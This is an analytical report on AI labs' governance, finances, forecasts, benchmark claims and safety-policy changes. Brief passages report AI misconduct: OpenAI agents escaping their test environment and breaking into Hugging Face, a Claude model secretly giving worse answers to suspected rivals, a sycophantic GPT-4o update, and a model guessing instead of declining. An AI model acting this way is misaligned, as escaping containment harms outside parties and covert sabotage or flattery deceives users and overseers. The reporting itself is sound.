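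This is some evidence against the idea that computing contracts produce the gap. If they did, Anthropic should be less candid than Alphabet, because its commitments are much larger relative to its revenue. But the companies also differ in other ways. An AI disaster could destroy nearly all of Anthropic's business but a smaller part of Alphabet's, so the danger matters more to Anthropic's investors. Anthropic also sells itself as the careful lab, so its customers and staff expect it to discuss the danger.

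### Who can overrule Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic has tried to limit the pressure that investors can put on it. It has five classes of shares, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% in total on most matters | Yes |
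| N | Suppliers such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through one share | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one share | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. Delaware law gives its directors wide discretion over how to do this. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so a person harmed by one of Anthropic's models can't use it to sue. The law therefore protects directors who delay a profitable release for safety reasons, but it seldom requires them to.

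The trust is supposed to choose directors who will take the public purpose seriously. Four of its five seats were filled in October 2026, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The trustees' power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can replace most of the directors, who can replace the executives, but the trustees don't approve individual releases. If Anthropic's executives misjudged a danger, the trustees might learn of it only afterwards.

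The founders hold a special share that controls most other shareholder votes, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The share disappears if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Anthropic says outside shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

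These rules protect Anthropic from impatient outsiders better than from the financial interests of its own people. Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which would still leave them with about $4 billion. Many employees own shares too. In the experiments on auditors and lawsuits, much smaller stakes changed how people judged evidence.

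The structure also doesn't remove the company's need for money. Shareholders who can't outvote the founders can still refuse to buy more shares. The trustees can't cancel a computing contract. Mills notes that if Anthropic defaults on some obligations, it may trigger defaults on others and have to repay debts early. The directors would then have to weigh the company's public purpose against its survival.

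### AI-washing cases and investigations

US authorities have punished companies for false claims about AI, but mostly small companies whose claims were easy to check. In March 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. Delphia had told clients that it fed their data into its investment algorithms when it did not.

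Two later cases concerned human work that companies presented as automation. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but most orders still required human help. In April 2025 prosecutors and the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

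One settlement that did involve safety followed a 2024 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The FTC alleged that Evolv Technologies had made false claims about how well its AI-powered scanners detected weapons in schools. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. A customer can't discover that a lab underestimated its model's ability to help build a biological weapon as easily as a school can discover that a scanner missed a knife.

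Shareholder suits over data centers have so far concerned money and construction. In January 2026 investors sued the cloud company CoreWeave, alleging that it had overstated its ability to meet demand and understated its dependence on one outside developer. CoreWeave had cut its revenue forecast two months earlier because of delays at a developer's site.

Bondholders sued Oracle the same month under the Securities Act. They had bought part of an $18 billion bond issue in September 2025, and alleged that Oracle said it might borrow more when it already planned to. Within weeks of the bond issue, Oracle was seeking another $38 billion in loans for data centers. If the allegation is right, Oracle presented an existing plan as a possibility, much as Facebook did with misuse of data that had already occurred. But neither suit accuses a lab of misrepresenting what its models can do or how dangerous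 they are.

The FTC has come closer to examining labs' safety claims. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

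The FTC has to show that a lab's statement would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. Unlike investors who sue for fraud over a system card, it doesn't have to prove that the lab meant to deceive anyone. It could therefore act against a sincere but unfounded safety claim in a launch post, and it can compel the lab to hand over internal records that would show the claim was unfounded. The administration was already in open conflict with Anthropic, which makes it harder to draw conclusions from the investigation.

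By early December 2026, none of these cases or investigations had established that a leading lab made a false safety claim. This is only weak evidence that the labs have been honest. A subpoena only demands information, and the FTC's investigation was only months old. Anthropic's shares had been trading for about two weeks, and buyers may have until November 2029 to sue over its prospectus.

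## Capability claims compared with later results

Many capability claims come with a date, so checking them takes less time than deciding whether a lab misled anyone about safety, which may take regulators and courts years.

### How to grade a forecast

Grading a capability claim fairly requires the speaker's exact words, the date, a criterion for success and the result. It also requires a comparison with predictions by people who had no money at stake. AI has surprised nearly everyone, so a lab leader whose predicted date was a year too early may still have been closer than an outside expert whose date was ten years too late.

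Some well-known statements are too vague to grade. In September 2025 Sam Altman said that models developed in 2026 could be "quite surprising" (Fortune, 2025). A year later he told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". No result could clearly contradict either statement. Predictions that people recall afterwards don't count either. Dario Amodei said that he and his colleagues had foreseen in 2019 that AI models would soon earn billions of dollars, but he said this in 2025, when they already did.

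AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a small public scorecard. By mid-August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 forecasts and counted one as correct. But it logs the "loudest" predictions, and cautious ones rarely get much attention. The claims in the table below are also mostly famous, so they can't show how often lab leaders are wrong in general. The grades treat "may" and "might" as "more likely than not", which is harsh on careful speakers.

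| Speaker and date | Claim | Result | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk (xAI), April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | People still beat AI at many tasks | Missed |
| Altman (OpenAI), late 2024 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive in 2025 | AI did not outperform people at most paid work, which is OpenAI's definition | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Many programmers used agents, but few other workers relied on them | Partly true |
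| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2025 | AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025 | His drug company moved the date to the end of 2026 | Missed |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), January 2025 | AI able to work as a mid-level engineer in 2025 | Agents finished some tasks lasting hours, but he had set no test | Unclear |
| Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | About 50% at Anthropic after seven months | Missed |
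| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code in 12 months | Over 80% at Anthropic after 14 months | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | A model may reach Anthropic's threshold for help with weapons in 2025 | Anthropic could not rule this out in May | Probably true |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that find "novel insights" likely in 2026 | An OpenAI model proved a famous open problem in mathematics | True |
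| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI said it had met the goal, by its own measurements | Partly true |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most or all of software engineers' work in 6–12 months | Deadline is January 2027 | Open |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 | Deadline is December 2027 | Open |

Ten of the claims can now be judged, because nine deadlines have passed and Altman's June 2025 claim came true before its deadline. Five of the ten missed, all because they were too optimistic. But the misses came from four labs with very different finances. Google can pay for its lab with advertising revenue, and Hassabis's forecast was still at least a year too early. That forecast also depended on chemists and regulators, so the delay is weak evidence of what AI can do. Five misses are too few to show whether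 labs with larger obligations exaggerate more.

### Code written by AI

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", but he did not say whose code he meant.

If he meant everyone's code, he was far off. Other executives doubted him at the time. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, describes their disagreement over timing. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, expected a share of 20–30%. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited figures of about 30% at Microsoft and 29% for new Python functions by US programmers. Both figures probably lagged behind actual use, but not by enough to make the forecast correct.

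Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* takes the more generous view that he meant his own company. Redwood, an AI safety research group, estimated in the fall of 2025 that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into the company's shared software. The share was around 90% on a few teams, and closer to 90% overall if one counted scripts that engineers run once and throw away. These numbers are rough because Redwood relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff.

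Amodei defended the missed prediction, telling an interviewer that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer repeated the 90% figure, he added "on many teams". Journalists reported the first remark. Redwood concluded that his offhand statements deserve less trust than Anthropic's system cards, because the company has more ways to catch errors in a formal document.

The pattern continued in 2026, with individual Anthropic executives giving higher numbers than the company's published measurement. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said in January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, while Anthropic's own estimate was 70–90%. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May.

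Amodei was still right about the direction, and closer than people who thought the idea absurd. Daring Fireball's blogger had saved the forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it. His *Claim Chowder* (2026) conceded in March 2026 that AI might well be writing 90% of new code by then. Redwood took Amodei's wording to imply a 65% chance that the forecast would come true within six months. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss 35% of such predictions, so this miss alone is weak evidence of hype.

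### The automated research intern

OpenAI set its research intern target in October 2025 and announced on September 6, 2026 that it had met the target "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI published a lot of evidence that its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An agent that spent eight hours failing would count as much toward this figure as one that spent eight hours succeeding. OpenAI also reported that success rates had risen since January, but it used an AI system to judge success. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed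 at least one human intervention.

In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports more detailed figures that OpenAI gave in November. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

OpenAI's claim is defensible, because a human intern who needs help with half of their work is still an intern. But OpenAI chose the definition, ran the tests and announced the result, and these figures mostly concern tasks much shorter than "a few days". Still, it chose to publish the weak results, which a company trying only to impress investors could have left out.

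### Artificial general intelligence

Altman suggested in an interview that AGI might arrive in 2025. He was answering a question about what he was looking forward to, and may not have meant it as a forecast. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he later wrote, in January 2025, that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", and that by that summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term".

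Altman later suggested on a podcast that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much, according to Windows Central. In early 2026 he told *Forbes* that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes the correction he made a few days later, when he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and that AGI would still need many medium-sized breakthroughs.

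OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI never declared AGI while its contract with Microsoft attached money to the term. Its claims became bolder after the contract stopped doing so, though its models had also become much better.

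Goldman also quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He thought Altman had dropped the term AGI in 2025 to avoid regulation, and that labs were smarter to discuss it privately with investors. If he is right, a lab's public statements could understate what it promises investors. Leaked investor presentations would be the best way to check.

Musk's forecasts are easier to check. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares the April 2024 forecast with the one from August 2026 and argues that Musk simply moved the date from 2025 to 2027. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, offered to bet $1 million against each forecast and says Musk never replied. He believes that Musk makes such predictions to raise his companies' share prices. But Musk made overoptimistic forecasts about driverless cars long before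 he founded xAI, so habit could explain his AI forecasts as well as xAI's computing bills. Marcus has no shares to promote, but he isn't a neutral forecaster either, because his reputation depends on skepticism.

### Mathematics came early

Forecasters with no stake in AI have sometimes been much less accurate than the labs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, and AI experts how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters' average estimate was 2.3%, and the AI experts' was 8.6%. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold.

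A much harder result followed in September 2026, when OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Mathematicians had chosen those problems in 2000 as among the most important and difficult in their field. Altman's claim that 2026 would bring systems capable of new insights now looks cautious.

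Other expert doubts are harder to check against later results. In a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. They gave no date, and AI could solve famous problems in mathematics without being able to do most jobs, so solving those problems would not settle whether they were right.

The labs' successful forecasts were about what a model could do on a well-defined task, while their misses were more often about how much work AI would take over. A computer can check a proof in hours, but a company may need years to reorganize around a new tool, so lab leaders may understand their models well and still misjudge other businesses.

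### Choosing which scores to publish

A lab can also exaggerate what a model does today by choosing which test results to show. Meta did this when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. It advertised that its Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But Meta had submitted an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, a fact it mentioned only in the small print. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

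Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the launch. Testing many versions and publishing the best score inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If all 27 were equally good and luck typically moved each score up or down by 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

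Meta denied training its models on the test questions. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results were "fudged a little bit". Rivalry explains the episode at least as well as spending does. Meta had planned $60–65 billion of capital expenditure for 2025, but it had large advertising profits to pay for it, and it was under pressure from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose free models had just embarrassed it.

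In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored above 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The version released to the public in April 2025 scored about 10% when the research group Epoch AI tested it. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model and used more computing power. Epoch was also not fully independent, because OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems.

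Independent testers now confirm that the leading models have improved greatly, so labs evidently have real progress to report. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. The previous record was 169, and the gain was faster than the earlier trend.

A model's overall ranking can hide serious faults. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) looked at questions that models could not answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of them instead of declining to answer. In October the firm had measured a rate of 4% for one of Google's models. A customer who wants reliable facts may care more about that difference than about a few points on an overall index, but a lab has little reason to put a poor result in its launch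 post.

### More code, but few extra products

Labs also tell potential investors and customers that AI makes workers far more productive. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* three days after it announced that it had filed to go public. In it, the company said that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that a company with 100 people can "increasingly" do the work of one with 1,000.

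Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, because it measures lines of code but not their quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos as they would without AI, though Anthropic expected the real gain to be somewhat lower. Anthropic gave no measurement to support the comparison between companies of 100 and 1,000 people.

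People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In 2025 the evaluation group METR timed experienced programmers on real tasks, allowing AI on some and not on others. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured is a good reason to distrust polls about how much AI helps.

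*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) is one of two studies from that year that measured output directly. It followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the company did not have to undo a larger share of them later. This supports the labs' capability claims, although developers ordered to produce more changes might split the same work into smaller pieces.

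*AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase in coding, each release took more than twice as much coding as before.

Part of the gap arises because writing code is only part of a programmer's work. Suppose programmers spend 40% of their time writing code and 60% planning, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast and changes nothing else, a project that took 100 hours now takes 65 (60 + 40/8). Output per hour rises by about 54%, rather than the 700% it would rise if all the work sped up eightfold. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once AI writes code faster than people can check it.

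An investor would therefore be badly wrong to read "eight times as much code" as "eight times as many products", even if Anthropic counted every line correctly. Anthropic's customers have still increased their spending very quickly, so many of them must believe that AI is worth the money. That belief could come from real gains that these studies did not detect, or from the same mistaken impressions that METR's programmers had.

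### Warnings as advertising

Critics say that labs also promote their models by warning about them. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues that promises of AGI and fears of extinction both make AI seem enormously powerful. This encourages investors to fund it and governments to treat it as an arms race with China, and it draws public attention away from the flaws of existing products. The institute writes that people who voice these fears have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

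This argument is about the effects of warnings, so it could be right even if every warning were sincere. Altman promised much more capable models in an interview about their dangers, so one statement can both promote capability and warn of danger. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, offers a better test of sincerity by asking whether companies lobby for what they say in public. He points out that OpenAI tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

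Some warnings make poor advertising for AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, gave up his job at Anthropic in September 2026 to say that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

In April 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model had found thousands of severe, previously unknown software flaws, and it restricted access to the model. The technology site Tom's Hardware called the claim overstated. *Anthropic’s claims for Claude Mythos raise questions*, published by DeepLearning.AI, summarizes the site's objections that Anthropic had relied on 198 manually reviewed cases and that many of the flaws were in old software or would be impractical to exploit.

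The small number of reviews is a weaker objection than it seems. Anthropic reported that its reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 cases. If Anthropic chose those cases at random, the margin of error is only about 4 percentage points, and reviewers would probably agree with most of the other ratings too. The stronger objections are that Anthropic paid the reviewers, that it might have chosen favorable cases, and that a flaw can be severe in theory without being useful to an attacker.

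Anthropic said that by June Mythos had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, and that software companies were struggling to fix them fast enough. This was again the company's own count. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not planned this as a demonstration. The break-in showed that AI agents could carry out the kind of attack Anthropic had warned about, though it doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers for Mythos because it involved a different lab's models.

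AI Now's report described existing systems as flawed and the fears about them as a distraction. The break-in suggests that a flawed system can also be dangerous, since these unreliable agents were skilled enough to attack a company and did so without permission.

### Whether bold claims come before funding rounds

If labs exaggerate to raise money, their boldest claims should come shortly before they need it. Several examples fit:

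- Musk predicted AI smarter than any human in April 2024, the month before xAI announced a $6 billion funding round.
- OpenAI set its research-intern target in October 2025 alongside a $1.4 trillion computing plan, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* adds that on the same day the company completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital.
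- Anthropic filed to go public on June 1, 2026, a week after raising $65 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Three days later it warned that AI might soon improve itself. Nolan (2026) noted the timing, but also that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, which would hardly help it sell shares.

Other examples don't fit the idea that labs make bigger claims when they need money. On January 20, 2025, Altman told excited fans to cut their expectations "100x" (Fortune, 2025). The next day, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centers. That August, he played down the term AGI while OpenAI was still collecting money for a $40 billion funding round.

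Nobody appears to have properly measured whether labs' bold claims cluster around funding events, and examples can't settle the question because labs raise money so often. Suppose a lab has four evenly spaced funding events a year, and a critic counts any bold claim made within 30 days before or after one. Those periods cover 244 days, so about two-thirds of the lab's bold claims would look suspicious even if it chose the dates at random.

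A proper study would collect every public forecast by lab executives over several years and have people rate how bold each one is without knowing when it was made. It would also have to control for product launches, because a lab with an impressive new model has more to boast about and can raise money more easily. The hardest part would be learning when private talks with investors began, since a lab has usually persuaded its investors by the time it announces a funding round.

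## Release schedules and changes to safety rules

A lab gives something up when it delays a model or keeps an inconvenient safety rule, but not when it promises caution. Its decisions are therefore better evidence of its priorities than its statements are. The table lists the main decisions since early 2025 and the explanation that best fits the evidence for each.

| Date | Decision | Best explanation |
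| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety report | Rivalry |
| April 2025 | OpenAI gives safety testers days instead of months | Rivalry |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself weaker safeguards if a rival releases a risky model | Rivalry |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows a security rule eight days before a launch | Pressure to launch, from an unclear source |
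| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Rivalry, perhaps with investors' expectations |
| February 2026 | Anthropic refuses the US military's terms | Principle |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos | Fear of misuse, at low cost |
| June 2026 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | Government request |
| July 2026 | OpenAI pauses training after its agents escape | A safety incident |

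### Less time for safety tests

By April 2025, OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers for safety tests from months to days, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one tester called the change "reckless". The *Financial Times* spoke to eight people for the story, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

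OpenAI told the newspaper that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation lets a lab fit more testing into fewer days, but people need time to find some dangers. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the tests.

City AM links the hurry to OpenAI's race against Google, Meta and xAI. Take-or-pay contracts are an unlikely cause. OpenAI was so short of chips that spring that it limited how many images users could make, and it signed its largest computing contracts later in the year. Investors may have added to the pressure, since OpenAI had just agreed to a $40 billion funding round.

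In late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT, showed the risks of moving fast. The new version agreed with almost anything users said, and OpenAI withdrew it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that days before the withdrawal, an OpenAI employee had boasted that "releases are accelerating". OpenAI later admitted that some of its testers had felt something was off, but that it had launched the update anyway because users in trials liked it. The wish to please customers explains that decision better than debt does.

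Labs also published safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report until mid-April, and the first version had few details. Google described the March release as experimental. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July but didn't publish its safety document until August. Google could pay for its computing out of advertising profits, so a need for outside money can't fully explain the delays.

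Labs don't routinely publish how long they test each model, so outsiders can't tell whether testing has become shorter since 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that testers had only a few days. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and strengthening its defenses. The two periods aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's includes time for repairs, while the newspaper's covers only the time that testers had.

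Publishing a system card when a model is released can expose problems quickly. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's plan to go public, describes a safeguard disclosed in the card. If the model judged that someone was using it to develop a rival's frontier system, it would give worse answers without telling them. Researchers found the passage within hours, and about a day later Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. If Anthropic had published the card three weeks after the model, researchers could have relied on those worse answers until then.

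### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI updated its safety framework four days after the report on its testing. Under the new framework, OpenAI may weaken its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

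The clause about rivals has some logic. If anyone can already download a model that helps with cyberattacks, a second lab protects few people by refusing the same help. A lab with no debts would have the same reason to want such a clause. But if every lab adopts one, the least careful lab can lower the standard for all of them.

A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is closer to what critics suspect. Its framework required certain protections against theft for models that might help someone build a biological weapon. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a new version issued on May 14 no longer required those protections to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under the revised standard.

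The new rule may have been more realistic, since a determined employee is much harder to stop than an outsider. But a safety rule gives little protection if a lab relaxes it just before it applies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that labs should need much stronger reasons to change a rule when an event is pending, because people rationalize when they are rushing to release something. Anthropic relaxed its rule at a convenient moment before announcing its first computing contracts worth tens of billions of dollars that fall, so a lab can do this without bills of that size.

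### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the largest change to its safety rules on February 24, 2026. Under the previous policy, it promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did, and it had to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

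It replaced the old promise with three narrower ones:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will at least match their protection, and will delay until it can.
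- If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

For now, Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. None of the promises requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, the situation in which models of AI races predict the most danger.

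Under the new rules, Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it says are not "hard commitments". If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Later versions of the rules let the trust approve the reviewers, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

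Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful labs stopped, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before it had to pause to keep it. Kaplan may be sincere, but he is a founder with a stake worth about $20 billion, and competition is a more acceptable reason to give than pressure from investors.

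Other evidence supports his explanation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Google DeepMind's chief executive described this problem even though the lab has much less need to satisfy outside investors.

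Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion. It announced the funding on February 12, before it changed the policy, so investors didn't wait for the change, though they may have known it was coming. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that investors' expectations of growth made a real pause impossible, and notes that Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it loosened its policy. This is weak evidence, because the valuation rose from about $4 billion in 2023 to $380 billion, and a series of stricter policies over those years would also have come at higher and higher valuations.

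Anthropic also took on much of its computing bill later. Outside tallies put its commitments above $380 billion in June 2026, and the company reported $900.9 billion in November. This timing doesn't rule out a connection, because a company planning to sign such contracts would want to be free of a promise that could leave it with the bills and no new model to help pay them.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post replied that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy to him as an explicit commitment. The original policy supports both readings, because it "implicitly" required a pause in training if safeguards fell behind but let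 Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the change the policy's most significant update yet. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, their organization, GovAI, found that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing protection and judged an honest policy better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits Anthropic with openly admitting the change, though he thinks it has basically given up on firm limits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends reversing "the backsliding on pause commitments".

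### What restraint cost the labs

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general sale and offered it only to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. By June about 200 organizations had access. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, reports that Anthropic charged them five times the price of its Opus model but committed up to $100 million in free credits.

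Those credits were worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter. The sales it gave up could have been worth much more, depending on how much computing Mythos uses. If a group of chips can produce either five million words an hour with Opus or one million with Mythos, then at five times the price per word, Mythos earns the same as Opus. Restricting Mythos would then cost Anthropic nothing, as long as it had enough Opus customers to keep every chip busy. If the same chips could produce two million words an hour with Mythos, they would earn twice as much as with Opus, and Anthropic would lose that extra revenue by restricting Mythos.

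Outsiders don't know the true ratio. But Buntz reports that Anthropic and its competitors were tightening their usage limits that spring, which suggests they had more demand than their chips could serve. The shortage probably made it cheaper for Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

A government order gives a rough idea of what a wider restriction costs. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on general sale, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. The government let them return on July 1, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

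Anthropic had projected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million for that quarter. The actual figures were about $11.6 billion and $974 million, even though the company couldn't sell its two best models for the last 18 days. The projection may not have counted on much revenue from Fable, and customers could use older models while they waited. Still, the result suggests that a delay of a few weeks costs a fast-growing lab little, though a six-month delay could cost far more if competitors launched new models in that time.

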